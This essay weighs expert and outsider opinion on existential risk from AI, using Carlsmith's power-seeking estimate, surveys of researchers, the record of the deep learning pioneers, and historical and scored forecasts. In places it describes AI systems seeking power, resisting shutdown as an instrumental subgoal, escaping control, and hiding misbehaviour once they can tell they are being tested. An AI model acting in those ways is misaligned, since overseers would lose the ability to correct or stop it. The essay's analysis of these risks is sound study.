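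*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022) makes an estimate of this kind in six steps. It covers the period to 2070 and only one route to disaster, in which AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The steps and probabilities below are Carlsmith's, and the right-hand column adds the knowledge each step seems to need.

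| Step | Probability | Knowledge that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy | 65% | AI engineering, economics of computing |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | Business, military planning |
| Versions that would not seek power are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | Alignment research |
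| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Alignment research, safety engineering, regulation |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | Security, politics, military history |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Moral philosophy |

Joseph Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" multiplies the probabilities of six steps to estimate about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. AI engineers have special expertise on the first step, whether it will be feasible to build the relevant AI systems, and some on the next few, but hardly any on the last two. The final step is a judgment about how bad it would be for humans to lose power to AI, not a forecast of events.

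Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he put low and high values into every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he reports that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

### What the multiplication leaves out

The parts depend on one another. Suppose the panel thinks the world is equally likely to be careful or reckless about AI. In the careful world, the chance of dangerous misbehaviour or misuse is 5%, and safeguards then fail 2% of the time. In the reckless world, the figures are 35% and 18%. The averages are 20% and 10%, the numbers the panel used. Multiplying those averages understates the risk, which is now 2.6%, because most of the dangerous events happen in the reckless world, where safeguards are also weaker.

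If an official asks an expert how often safeguards fail, the answer would be 10%. But the official needs to know how often they would fail if an AI system had already gone badly wrong, which is 16% with these figures. If each expert answers separately, the difference is easy to miss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes one way the dependence could arise, through competitive pressure that weakens safeguards. Carlsmith worries that people may also treat the steps as less connected than they are because they find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true.

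A chain also covers only the routes that somebody thought to include. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, since such a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. He also leaves out people using AI to seize power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* objects to multiplying one universal list of factors, because their relevance varies with the route. For example, a system's ability to act without human help matters much more if it is escaping control than if a terrorist is asking it for instructions.

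The number of steps can bias the result too. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so a long chain tends to produce a low final probability. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps and again got about 5%, but he admits this was a weak check because he had grown used to his first answer.

Engineers who work on dangerous machinery have tools for some of these problems. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one failure and follows what might happen next, with a probability at every branch. Both can show several routes at once. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) discusses these methods for AI but finds few systematic ways to assign probabilities to the scenarios. Engineers can therefore help map how AI accidents might unfold, but the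 probabilities in those maps are still judgments.

### Whether the dispute is technical at all

Some scholars think that even the question of how capable AI will become is less technical than it looks. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, studied the dispute over whether AI will transform society. They argue that the two sides disagree much more about history and technological change than about the technology itself.

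They find that the dispute rests on three questions that science cannot settle. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether we would recognise it. The second is how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology. The third is whether innovation will speed up, continue at a steady pace or stagnate as each discovery gets harder to make.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have argued for years about the last of these. Kurzweil sees accelerating growth in the history of technology, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. Fisher and Severini think both men assume too much. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but internet use in the United States has since passed 90%.

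Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and said his own worry comes from being "mildly depressed". Yet politicians often treat the technical community as if it held a single expert view, as the UN Secretary-General did when he responded to the 2023 extinction statement. Fisher and Severini want to widen what counts as expertise and bring in many more philosophers of history, science and technology, along with political theorists. They also blame universities for leaving these questions to the technology industry.

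Forecasts of AI capability do need technical knowledge. A philosopher of history can point out that an exponential curve and an S-curve look alike at the start, but judging which one AI is on requires knowing what might flatten the curve, such as a shortage of chips or good training data. Fisher and Severini accept that many debates about AI's development are highly technical, and that this justifies some deference from the public. Some of the doubts they report from sceptics are also technical, such as whether models get worse when they learn from other models' output, which researchers can test.

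Their argument is also narrower than it may seem. They set aside whether AI's effects would be good or bad, so they deal mostly with the first number in the panel's calculation. Engineers know more about that number than about the others. The case for widening expertise is stronger for containment, where the relevant facts concern governments and companies. But a wider panel isn't necessarily more accurate. If nobody can answer a question about the long-run course of technology, a philosopher of history won't answer it any better than an engineer, but may be better at noticing when the engineer has assumed an answer.

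### How much AI researchers know about the arguments

Many AI researchers have never studied the arguments about whether AI would turn against its makers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked researchers about several AI safety terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. For example, a system told to cure a disease and one told to make money would both do worse at their tasks if somebody switched them off, so both would have a reason to prevent that.

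Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies (about 10%). Most of those he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

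In Field's detailed results, 21% of the sample said they knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the rest knew a little. His abstract understates this familiarity by saying that only 21% had heard of it. Still, nearly everyone was familiar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method. Some respondents may also have known the idea without knowing its name, since about half agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives to preserve themselves, which is close to what the term means.

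The people least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. A comparison based on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, shows a larger difference, but only about 25 people knew the term. About four of them (15%) agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it.

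Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. If so, an AI researcher who dismisses the danger without having met the main arguments resembles Ballantyne's trespassers, who lack evidence needed to answer the question. But concern may come first. Researchers who worry about AI may seek out the literature on its risks, while those who find the idea silly never read it. The safety researchers in the sample learned these terms for their work, and many presumably chose that work because they were already worried, so they could account for much of the correlation.

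Field ran an experiment that might have helped to separate the two readings. Participants rated their agreement with the same statements before and after reading one of four short passages, which were randomly assigned. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Views barely changed, whichever passage people read. This is weak evidence against the idea that ignorance explains low concern, because people learn little about a field from a few minutes of reading, and only 87 people continued the survey past this stage, or about 22 per passage.

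A survey with a 10% response rate can't show what AI researchers in general believe, and Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. But the survey gives an official good reason to ask researchers, whether sceptical or worried, which arguments they have read.

### The standing of the pioneers

The most famous AI researchers present the same problem. Hinton and Bengio warn of disaster and LeCun disagrees, although all three made their names in deep learning, the use of large neural networks. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an online essay, is about how much their views should count. Its author had seen a sceptical friend change his mind because of Hinton's warnings.

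The essay credits the three pioneers with decades of experience and with being right about neural networks, which they kept working on through years when progress was slow and most of the field preferred other methods. But they may have been right partly for the wrong reason. They liked neural networks because the brain has them, while the essay attributes the method's success mainly to mathematical properties that nobody understood well at the time. They also failed to foresee how fast AI would improve in the years before their warnings, and the people building current models know those models better than they do. The essay concludes that the three deserve more weight than most other sources on AI risk, but less than leading experts in more settled subjects.

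That seems right for the question of capability. On the other parts, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree even though all three understand how neural networks learn as well as almost anyone, so that knowledge alone can't settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Counting them as two votes against one doesn't help much either, because their judgments of the technology have common roots. LeCun worked in Hinton's research group after his doctorate, and Bengio later worked with LeCun at Bell Labs on a system for reading handwritten cheques.

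Hinton's own numbers have changed a good deal. 凤凰网's *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that he said in September 2026 that 10% seemed a reasonable figure for the chance of human extinction but that nobody really knew how to estimate it. In October, Alpañés's *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (2026) quoted him as putting the chance that AI "will destroy us" at 1%. He may have had different events or dates in mind. Even if he did, an official would be wrong to treat either number as a measurement, and would learn more by asking Hinton what he expects to happen and why.

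We can judge Hinton by one well-known forecast. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. Since then the number of practising radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%. Hospitals are short of them, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025.

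Hinton was largely right about the technology, at least under test conditions. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, notes that by 2017 a model could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and that American regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models. She gives several reasons why the jobs survived:

- Models often do worse in real hospitals than in tests, and accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital they were not trained on.
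- Regulators set a much higher bar for software that works without a doctor, and many insurers will not cover its mistakes.
- Interpreting images took up only 36% of radiologists' time in one study of three hospitals. They also supervise scans, teach, and talk to other doctors and to patients.

A hospital manager or an insurance lawyer could have told Hinton most of this in 2016. He later explained that he had been talking only about image analysis, and CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that he admitted speaking too broadly. In terms of the panel's calculation, he knew a lot about capability but took the behaviour of institutions for granted.

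Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has used the radiology forecast to attack Hinton's 10% estimate. The forecast is a fair reason to discount Hinton's views on how quickly society will adopt AI, but a weaker reason to discount his views on whether a capable system would turn on its makers. Institutions may also fail to contain a dangerous system even though they slowed down a useful one, because somebody building a weapon would not wait for regulators and insurers as hospitals did.

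Hinton also gives advice about institutions. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. Expertise in deep learning is little help in designing one. People who have run international inspections of nuclear or chemical plants would know much better whether such a body could work.

### Stakes and selection

Another advantage nuclear inspectors and other outsiders have over people in AI companies is that they usually have no money in the industry. It is often hard to tell whether financial interests lead an insider to overstate the risk or understate it. The investor Marc Andreessen has accused AI executives who warn of disaster of wanting regulations that would keep out new competitors, but Andreessen invests in AI and would gain from lighter rules. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence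 warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, remarks that people who bought shares in Anthropic's stock market offering can't say that its head, Dario Amodei, didn't warn them. A company selling shares has a legal motive to mention dangers, since investors may sue over risks it hid, but it also has a motive to play them down to attract buyers. An official who can't tell which motive is stronger should not raise or lower an insider's estimate for that reason alone, but can treat it as less informative.

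Developers also don't bear most of the harm they might cause. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who named users and the general public as the most exposed to AI's dangers. The experts put the most responsibility for dealing with those dangers on developers and on governments and other bodies that set rules. This mismatch matters more for how much risk a company will accept than for how well its staff can estimate it, because a company could judge the danger accurately and go ahead anyway.

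Selection is harder to correct for than money because it can affect people who are sincere. Carlsmith writes that the people he talks to most about AI risk are "*heavily* selected for being concerned", and that he is too, having chosen to work on the subject. He tried to allow for this in his estimates and found it difficult. Companies select differently, because people who think the work is too dangerous may refuse to join or, like Hinton at Google, leave, so a survey of current staff misses them.

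Surveys can introduce further selection bias. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which strongly influenced elite opinion on AI risk, based its estimate of when human-level AI would arrive on polls of experts. Fisher and Severini point out that in the more recent poll only 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised. People who attend a conference on human-level AI probably already think the subject is worth discussing.

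Outsiders are self-selected as well. Most physicists and economists never comment on AI risk, and those who do may be unusually alarmed or unusually irritated by other people's alarm. Those who own no shares in AI companies may still want to sell a book or support a political party. But outsiders are less likely to make the mistakes that insiders share, so their agreement with insiders counts for more when they base it on their own evidence.

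The most useful evidence from outside the field is probably experience with other dangerous technologies. Carlsmith uses climate change as an example of how slowly institutions can respond to a warning. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and emissions were still a problem more than thirty years after a scientific consensus formed. A historian of that episode could help a forecaster question the assumption that governments will act once the danger is clear.

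Experience in safety engineering may also mislead. Safety engineers in many industries rely on small accidents to reveal faults before a large one happens. Carlsmith expects early AI systems to provide similar warnings, but fewer as the systems improve, because a more capable system can better predict which behaviour people would notice and correct. A faulty valve, by contrast, works no differently when it is being inspected. Before relying on a nuclear engineer's judgment of AI safeguards, an official should ask how much that judgment depends on the machine being unable to tell when it is being tested.

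## Historical cases of eminent scientists judging outside their fields

Experience in one field can help or mislead someone judging a different field, and the history of science has famous examples of both. When a laureate speaks about AI, people often cite these examples to argue for or against listening to the laureate.

### Outsiders who were wrong

Linus Pauling, Ballantyne's main example of trespassing, already had Nobel prizes in chemistry and peace when he took up vitamin C. In *Vitamin Crusader* (1995), he describes finding several reports in the medical literature that high doses gave some protection against colds, although medical authorities denied that the vitamin did anything except prevent scurvy. He published *Vitamin C and the Common Cold* in 1970. According to the article *Linus Pauling* (1999), he had pooled four very poor studies and concluded that vitamin C could prevent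 more than half of all colds.

One trial Pauling relied on gave children at a skiing camp a gram of vitamin C a day, and they had fewer and shorter colds. The review *Vitamin C supplementation and the common cold* finds that Pauling was too bold in extending this result to everyone, but was right, against the consensus, that vitamin C has some effect on colds. Later trials support both conclusions. Hemilä and Chalker's 2013 Cochrane review found that regular doses barely changed how often ordinary people caught colds, but shortened adults' colds by about 8%. Among marathon runners, skiers and soldiers under heavy physical strain, vitamin C roughly halved the number of colds. The skiing camp trial may therefore have shown a real effect that ordinary people don't get.

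*Linus Pauling, vitamin C, and the common cold* recounts how Pauling's book greatly increased demand for vitamin C. Tyrrell (1977) complained in the *British Medical Journal* that the cover of a later book listed Pauling's Nobel prizes above a promise of protection against swine flu, so that an ordinary reader would think the promise came from the highest scientific authority. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which people who see that someone is good at one thing assume they are good at others. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, suggest reading an outsider's prediction without the name on it, or imagining that the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber wrote it. Read without his name, Pauling's claim that vitamin C could prevent half of all colds was supported by only four weak studies.

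The physicist Lord Kelvin had a much better argument for his estimate of the age of the Earth. In 1862 he assumed that the planet had started out molten and had been cooling ever since by conduction, like a hot stone. Miners knew that rock gets warmer with depth. In a cooling stone this rise becomes gentler over time, so its steepness today shows how long the stone has been cooling:

age = T² / (πκG²)

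Here T is the starting temperature, G is how much the temperature now rises per metre of depth, and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. Using a starting temperature of about 3,900°C and a rise of 1°C every 27 metres, Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 98 million years old. Geologists, and the biologist T. H. Huxley, thought it must be older. It is about 4.5 billion years old.

In *Wrong turns and dead ends*, a review of Mario Livio's book about great scientists' blunders, Fisher (2013) argues that Kelvin got the Earth's age wrong mainly because he left out convection. Hot rock deep in the Earth moves slowly and carries heat upwards, so the temperature near the surface keeps rising steeply with depth for much longer than it would with conduction alone. John Perry, a former pupil of Kelvin's, added convection to the calculation in 1895 and found that the Earth could be as much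 as three billion years old, but Kelvin refused to change his mind. Fisher says that radioactive heat made little difference, though many accounts blame Kelvin's ignorance of radioactivity.

Kelvin was a skilled physicist, and Perry corrected him with more physics. Kelvin's mistake was to dismiss the geologists' evidence. He should have inferred from it that one of his assumptions was wrong, even though the geologists could not say which. His estimate for the age of the Sun was also far too low, but that error is easier to excuse. Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* points out that correcting it took new physics, since nobody in Kelvin's time knew about the nuclear reactions that power the Sun.

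Simon Newcomb, one of the most honoured American astronomers of his day, argued in *McClure's Magazine* in 1901 that a flying machine big enough to carry a person would need some new metal or new force. He reasoned that doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but the area of its wings by only four. He was still doubtful in October 1903, and the Wright brothers flew that December. Yudkowsky accuses scientists who said that people would never fly in machines heavier than air of making up their pessimism, which is unfair to Newcomb because he gave an argument for his.

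Newcomb's arithmetic was correct, but it does not show that flight is impossible. Lift also increases with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can stay up if it flies about 41% faster. That requires an engine with about 41% more power for its weight, and engineers were then making petrol engines lighter. The Wrights also had evidence that Newcomb lacked, from wind tunnel tests of model wings and hundreds of glides.

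### Rutherford's error in his own field

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, made a similar mistake about his own subject. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good evidence, because physicists were splitting atoms by firing protons at them, and so few protons hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released. But the year before, in Rutherford's own laboratory, James Chadwick had discovered the neutron, which has no electric charge and so can enter a nucleus much more easily. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of Rutherford's speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. Enrico Fermi's team produced one in Chicago in December 1942.

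Fermi once put the chance of nuclear weapons at 10%. Yudkowsky writes that this may have been a reasonable estimate, because every route to a bomb may have depended on natural uranium containing enough of one scarce isotope. Unlike Rutherford, Fermi also left some room for being wrong.

Pauling also made a famous mistake in chemistry. Fisher describes how Pauling proposed a three-chain structure for DNA, which has two chains, and kept trying to save it with small changes. We can't tell from Pauling's errors alone whether he was less reliable on medicine than on chemistry.

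### Outsiders who were right

Alfred Wegener was a meteorologist when he proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. Others had noticed that the coasts of Africa and South America seem to fit together. Wegener added evidence from matching rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic, and from traces of ancient glaciers in places that are now hot. His knowledge of climate helped him see that these traces made sense if the land had moved.

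Most geologists rejected continental drift for about fifty years, with some reason. The forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move a continent, and he thought Greenland was moving by metres a year, when the real speed is a few centimetres a year. Geologists accepted the idea in the 1960s, after surveys of the ocean floor showed new crust forming and spreading. Wegener's critics could refute his mechanism without refuting his main claim, which was correct, that the continents had moved.

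Luis Alvarez, a Nobel laureate in physics, studied the extinction of the dinosaurs with his geologist son, Walter, and two nuclear chemists. Walter had been studying a thin layer of clay in Italy that formed at the time of the extinction. To find out how long the clay took to build up, the team measured its iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but arrives steadily in dust from space. They found about thirty times the normal amount, far too much for dust to explain. In 1980 they proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometres across had hit the Earth. Many palaeontologists resisted the idea, and Luis compared them to stamp collectors. In 1991 geologists identified a buried crater in Mexico of about the right size and age.

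Alvarez brought a measurement method that palaeontologists did not use, and other laboratories could check the result. He also worked with a geologist from the beginning, as Ballantyne recommends for people entering another field.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no partner in AI and no measurements. His 1965 RAND Corporation report, *Alchemy and AI*, compared AI research to alchemy. Armstrong and colleagues credit him with seeing a pattern in the field's short history: early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. He expected the optimism of 1965 to fade in the same way, and it did. He also saw that computers would struggle with ambiguous language, and that people rely on context and unconscious mental processes. AI researchers of the time paid too little attention to both points.

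Armstrong and colleagues contrast Dreyfus with four of the field's founders, who in 1955 proposed a two-month workshop at Dartmouth College. The founders had built computers and worked out much of the relevant theory, and their plan divided the problem into sensible parts. They expected that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language or form concepts. Anyone comparing credentials would have trusted them over Dreyfus, but progress was much slower than they expected.

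Dreyfus went too far as well. He suggested that digital computers might be near their limit and that intelligent machines would have to be non-digital. Digital computers have since become good at the kinds of language he thought they couldn't handle. Two years after his report, he lost a game of chess to a computer program.

According to Armstrong and colleagues, people in 1965 had good reason to doubt Dreyfus, but the experts should have been less certain and watched to see whether the pattern continued. In his favour, Dreyfus knew the field's work well and made claims that researchers could test. He also may not have been a complete outsider. Armstrong and colleagues see no special expertise on the mind in his background, but he had co-translated a book by Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a philosopher known for his work on perception.

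### Why a list of cases gives no error rate

Sorting the cases into a table shows what is missing.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Insider** | Doctors who doubted Pauling, geologists who doubted Kelvin. *Missing: almost all routine expert judgments* | Rutherford on atomic power, the Dartmouth founders, Pauling on DNA. *Missing: ordinary mistakes that colleagues quietly corrected* |
| **Outsider** | Wegener, Alvarez, Dreyfus in part. *Missing: outsiders who agreed with the field and were right* | Pauling on vitamin C, Kelvin, Newcomb. *Missing: wrong outsiders whom everyone has forgotten* |

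The bottom row has three outsiders on each side, but that doesn't mean outsiders are right half the time. Suppose outsiders made 1,000 judgments against a field, 100 right and 900 wrong. If historians remember 3% of the right ones, because they make good stories, and one in 300 of the wrong ones, the row has three of each. The row would be the same if 900 were right and 100 wrong, and historians remembered one in 300 of the right ones and 3% of the wrong ones.

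Cases of insiders being right are the hardest to find because nothing memorable happens. People rarely write about an engineer who correctly said that a bridge would stand. Lists of failed predictions therefore make experts look worse than they are, and lists of vindicated rebels do the same to the critics of rebels.

In *How Common Are Science Failures?*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander estimates how often a whole field stubbornly rejects a well-known correct view defended mostly by people outside the scientific establishment. He finds three cases since 1900: Soviet biology under Trofim Lysenko, Freudian psychoanalysis and behaviourism. He guesses that about fifty fields have each had five theories as important as these, which gives 250 chances to fail and a failure rate of 1.2%. He raises the rate to 3.6% to allow for failures that nobody has discovered yet.

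The total is a guess, and the count of failures could easily be off. A commenter noticed that two of the three failures come from the field Alexander knows best, and that the third is extremely famous. Someone trained in geology might have added the rejection of continental drift, which would raise the rate from 1.2% to 1.6%. The estimate is still useful as a reminder that the total is large, but it is about whole fields, so it does not measure how often a particular outsider is right.

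### Scoring everything a person predicted

A researcher can avoid this kind of selection by choosing the people first and then scoring all the predictions they made. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried this in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He asked the research group Arb to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. They were famous for their stories, so he was not choosing them for the accuracy of their predictions.

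Arb ignored the fiction and searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. Its scorers judged whether each prediction about technology had come true, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). These are the results for predictions at least thirty years ahead, where "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5:

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out ambiguous | Share right, difficult only |
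|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he wrongly predicted that cars would by then increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were easy to make, such as that there would be no time travel.

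Karnofsky thinks the overall record is fine for people who were mostly guessing. Leech (2022) says in Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Both verdicts are impressions, since nobody knows what score an ordinary well-read person would have got. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated ones. If we count the ambiguous predictions as failures, Asimov drops to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%. These scores don't measure calibration, because Arb didn't try to estimate how confident the writers were.

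In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles, giving 2 points for a clear success, 1 for an ambiguous case or near miss, and 0 for a clear failure. The model agreed with Arb on seven of the ten predictions that both had found. Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the model's results closer to Arb's, so two independent scorers might agree less.

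The programmer Dan Luu got much worse results for people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He scored Ray Kurzweil at 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku at 3%, and no one on the list he could score exceeded 10%. Luu thinks most of them knew their topics only well enough for party conversation. The people he found more accurate, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right, knew their subjects deeply. That supports trusting insiders, but Luu admits he chose the accurate group from memory after everyone on the Wikipedia list had done badly. Yegge was also mostly predicting five to ten years ahead.

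Kurzweil's scores as a forecaster depend heavily on who rates his predictions and how the ratings are combined. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book into 172 statements, which nine volunteers judged. Of their 531 ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true". Kurzweil's own reviews had credited him with 102 out of 108 on one count and 127 out of 147 on another. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply to Luu, reports a later set of volunteers' ratings for 105 predictions about 2019. Fourteen predictions were true by their most common rating, six by their median rating, and three if the average rating had to round to "true".

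### Predictions of when human-level AI would arrive

The best-known comparison of experts and non-experts on AI turned out to contain a mistake. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions dating back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range. The paper counted 62 as expert and 33 as non-expert. About a third of the expert predictions (21) and two fifths of the others (13) put such AI 16 to 25 years in the future, and 15 older predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were no different from anyone else's.

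Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had apparently misread a column of their spreadsheet, and they agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, among others, were in both groups. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

- Researchers trying to build general AI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, and more than 75 years away in 8%.
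- Other AI researchers did so in 27% and 23%.
- Futurists did so in 47% and 20%.
- Everyone else did so in 13% and 50%.

The data are thin, but the groups do look different, so the paper gives no good reason to think the experts' knowledge made no difference. The gap doesn't show that the experts were more accurate, and selection could explain some of it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

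Polling a whole group avoids the bias in which opinions get published. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a poll at a 2006 conference for Dartmouth's fiftieth anniversary, which many prominent AI researchers attended. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 said it would take more than fifty years. Progress since then has made "never" look much less plausible. In a poll of British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s, about half of those who answered a question on machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

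### Clarke's law and the two ways to be wrong

In 1962, Clarke proposed a rule based on the failures of eminent scientists. It holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says that it is impossible.

Newcomb was 66 when he argued against flight and Rutherford was 62 when he called atomic power moonshine, so both fit Clarke's law. But Clarke discussed both men in the book where he proposed the law, and a rule will tend to fit the cases that inspired it. Kelvin fits less well because he was only 37 when he first put a limit on the age of the Earth, though he was still defending it in his seventies. Pauling and Alvarez were both in their late sixties when they made bold positive claims, and only Alvarez was right. The law is little help with such claims because it covers statements that something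 is possible, and saying that vitamin C prevents half of all colds is a much stronger claim than saying that it might.

The law also succeeds partly for a logical reason. Waiting can never disprove a scientist's claim that something is possible if the claim has no date, whereas a single success disproves a claim that it is impossible, and no number of failures finally proves that claim right. Scientists have also been right to call many things impossible. The law of conservation of energy has correctly predicted that every perpetual motion machine would fail, but no list of famous predictions counts each of those failures as a correct prediction.

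These dismissals usually failed because the speaker ruled out one method and thought they had ruled out all of them. Newcomb considered machines built from the materials and engines he knew, Rutherford considered firing protons at atoms, and Dreyfus did not foresee that AI researchers would find new methods. Each had identified a real obstacle. Dreyfus was right for decades, so a forecaster who took his report to mean "not soon" would have done well.

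In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, an outsider to agricultural economics, wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He had projected a trend and underestimated how people would respond to it. Farmers grew much more food per hectare, and the world's death rate fell. Luu reports that Ehrlich later changed "1970s" to "1970s and 1980s". Luu also looked informally at other well-known pessimists and found them no more accurate than the optimists.

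It can be hard to tell whether a warning failed. If people listen and prevent the disaster, the warning looks wrong, and if it had no date, the person who gave it can always say the disaster is still coming. Someone who says AI will cause a catastrophe should therefore say by when, and what they expect governments and companies to do in the meantime. Someone who says it won't should say which methods of building AI they have considered. Rutherford, for example, would have been right if he had said only that nobody would get useful power by firing protons at atoms.

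## Scored forecasts by specialists, outsiders and famous experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided the gaps in the historical record by collecting political experts' forecasts before the outcomes were known. He began in the mid-1980s and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The book is best known, not quite accurately, for showing that experts predict no better than chance. Its comparison of forecasts people made inside and outside their own specialties matters more for judging eminent outsiders.

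### How Tetlock tested the experts

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose jobs included commenting or advising on politics and economics. *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) reports 82,361 forecasts by 2003, while *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), which Tetlock co-wrote, gives about 29,000. Both numbers may be right, since a typical question asked for three probabilities and the larger number may count each one separately.

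Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes and that participants divided ten points among them. One question might ask whether a government would lose strength, keep its position or gain strength at the next election. Another might ask whether a country's economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by more than 3.25%, or by something in between. Participants answered some questions within the region or subject they specialised in and others outside it.

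Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and for discrimination (telling likely events from unlikely ones). The specialists typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field. Other ways of forecasting the same events compared with them like this:

- Experts from other specialties did about as well.
- Undergraduates at Berkeley did far worse.
- Simple rules, such as predicting that the recent trend would continue, generally did as well or better.
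- Statistical models fitted to past data did much better.

Years of experience made no difference to accuracy either. In *Everybody's an Expert*, his review of the book, Menand quotes Tetlock as seeing no reason to think distinguished political scientists read an emerging situation better than journalists or attentive newspaper readers.

The outsiders in this comparison were well-informed professionals, not ordinary members of the public. Tetlock found that a person who follows world affairs for a living can forecast an unfamiliar country about as well as a specialist on it. This finding doesn't extend to people who have barely followed the subject, and the students' scores are a good reason to be wary of them. LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter review also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that individuals who forecast well inside their specialty tended to forecast well outside it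 too, so something other than specialist knowledge carried over from one political subject to another.

### Whether the experts beat chance

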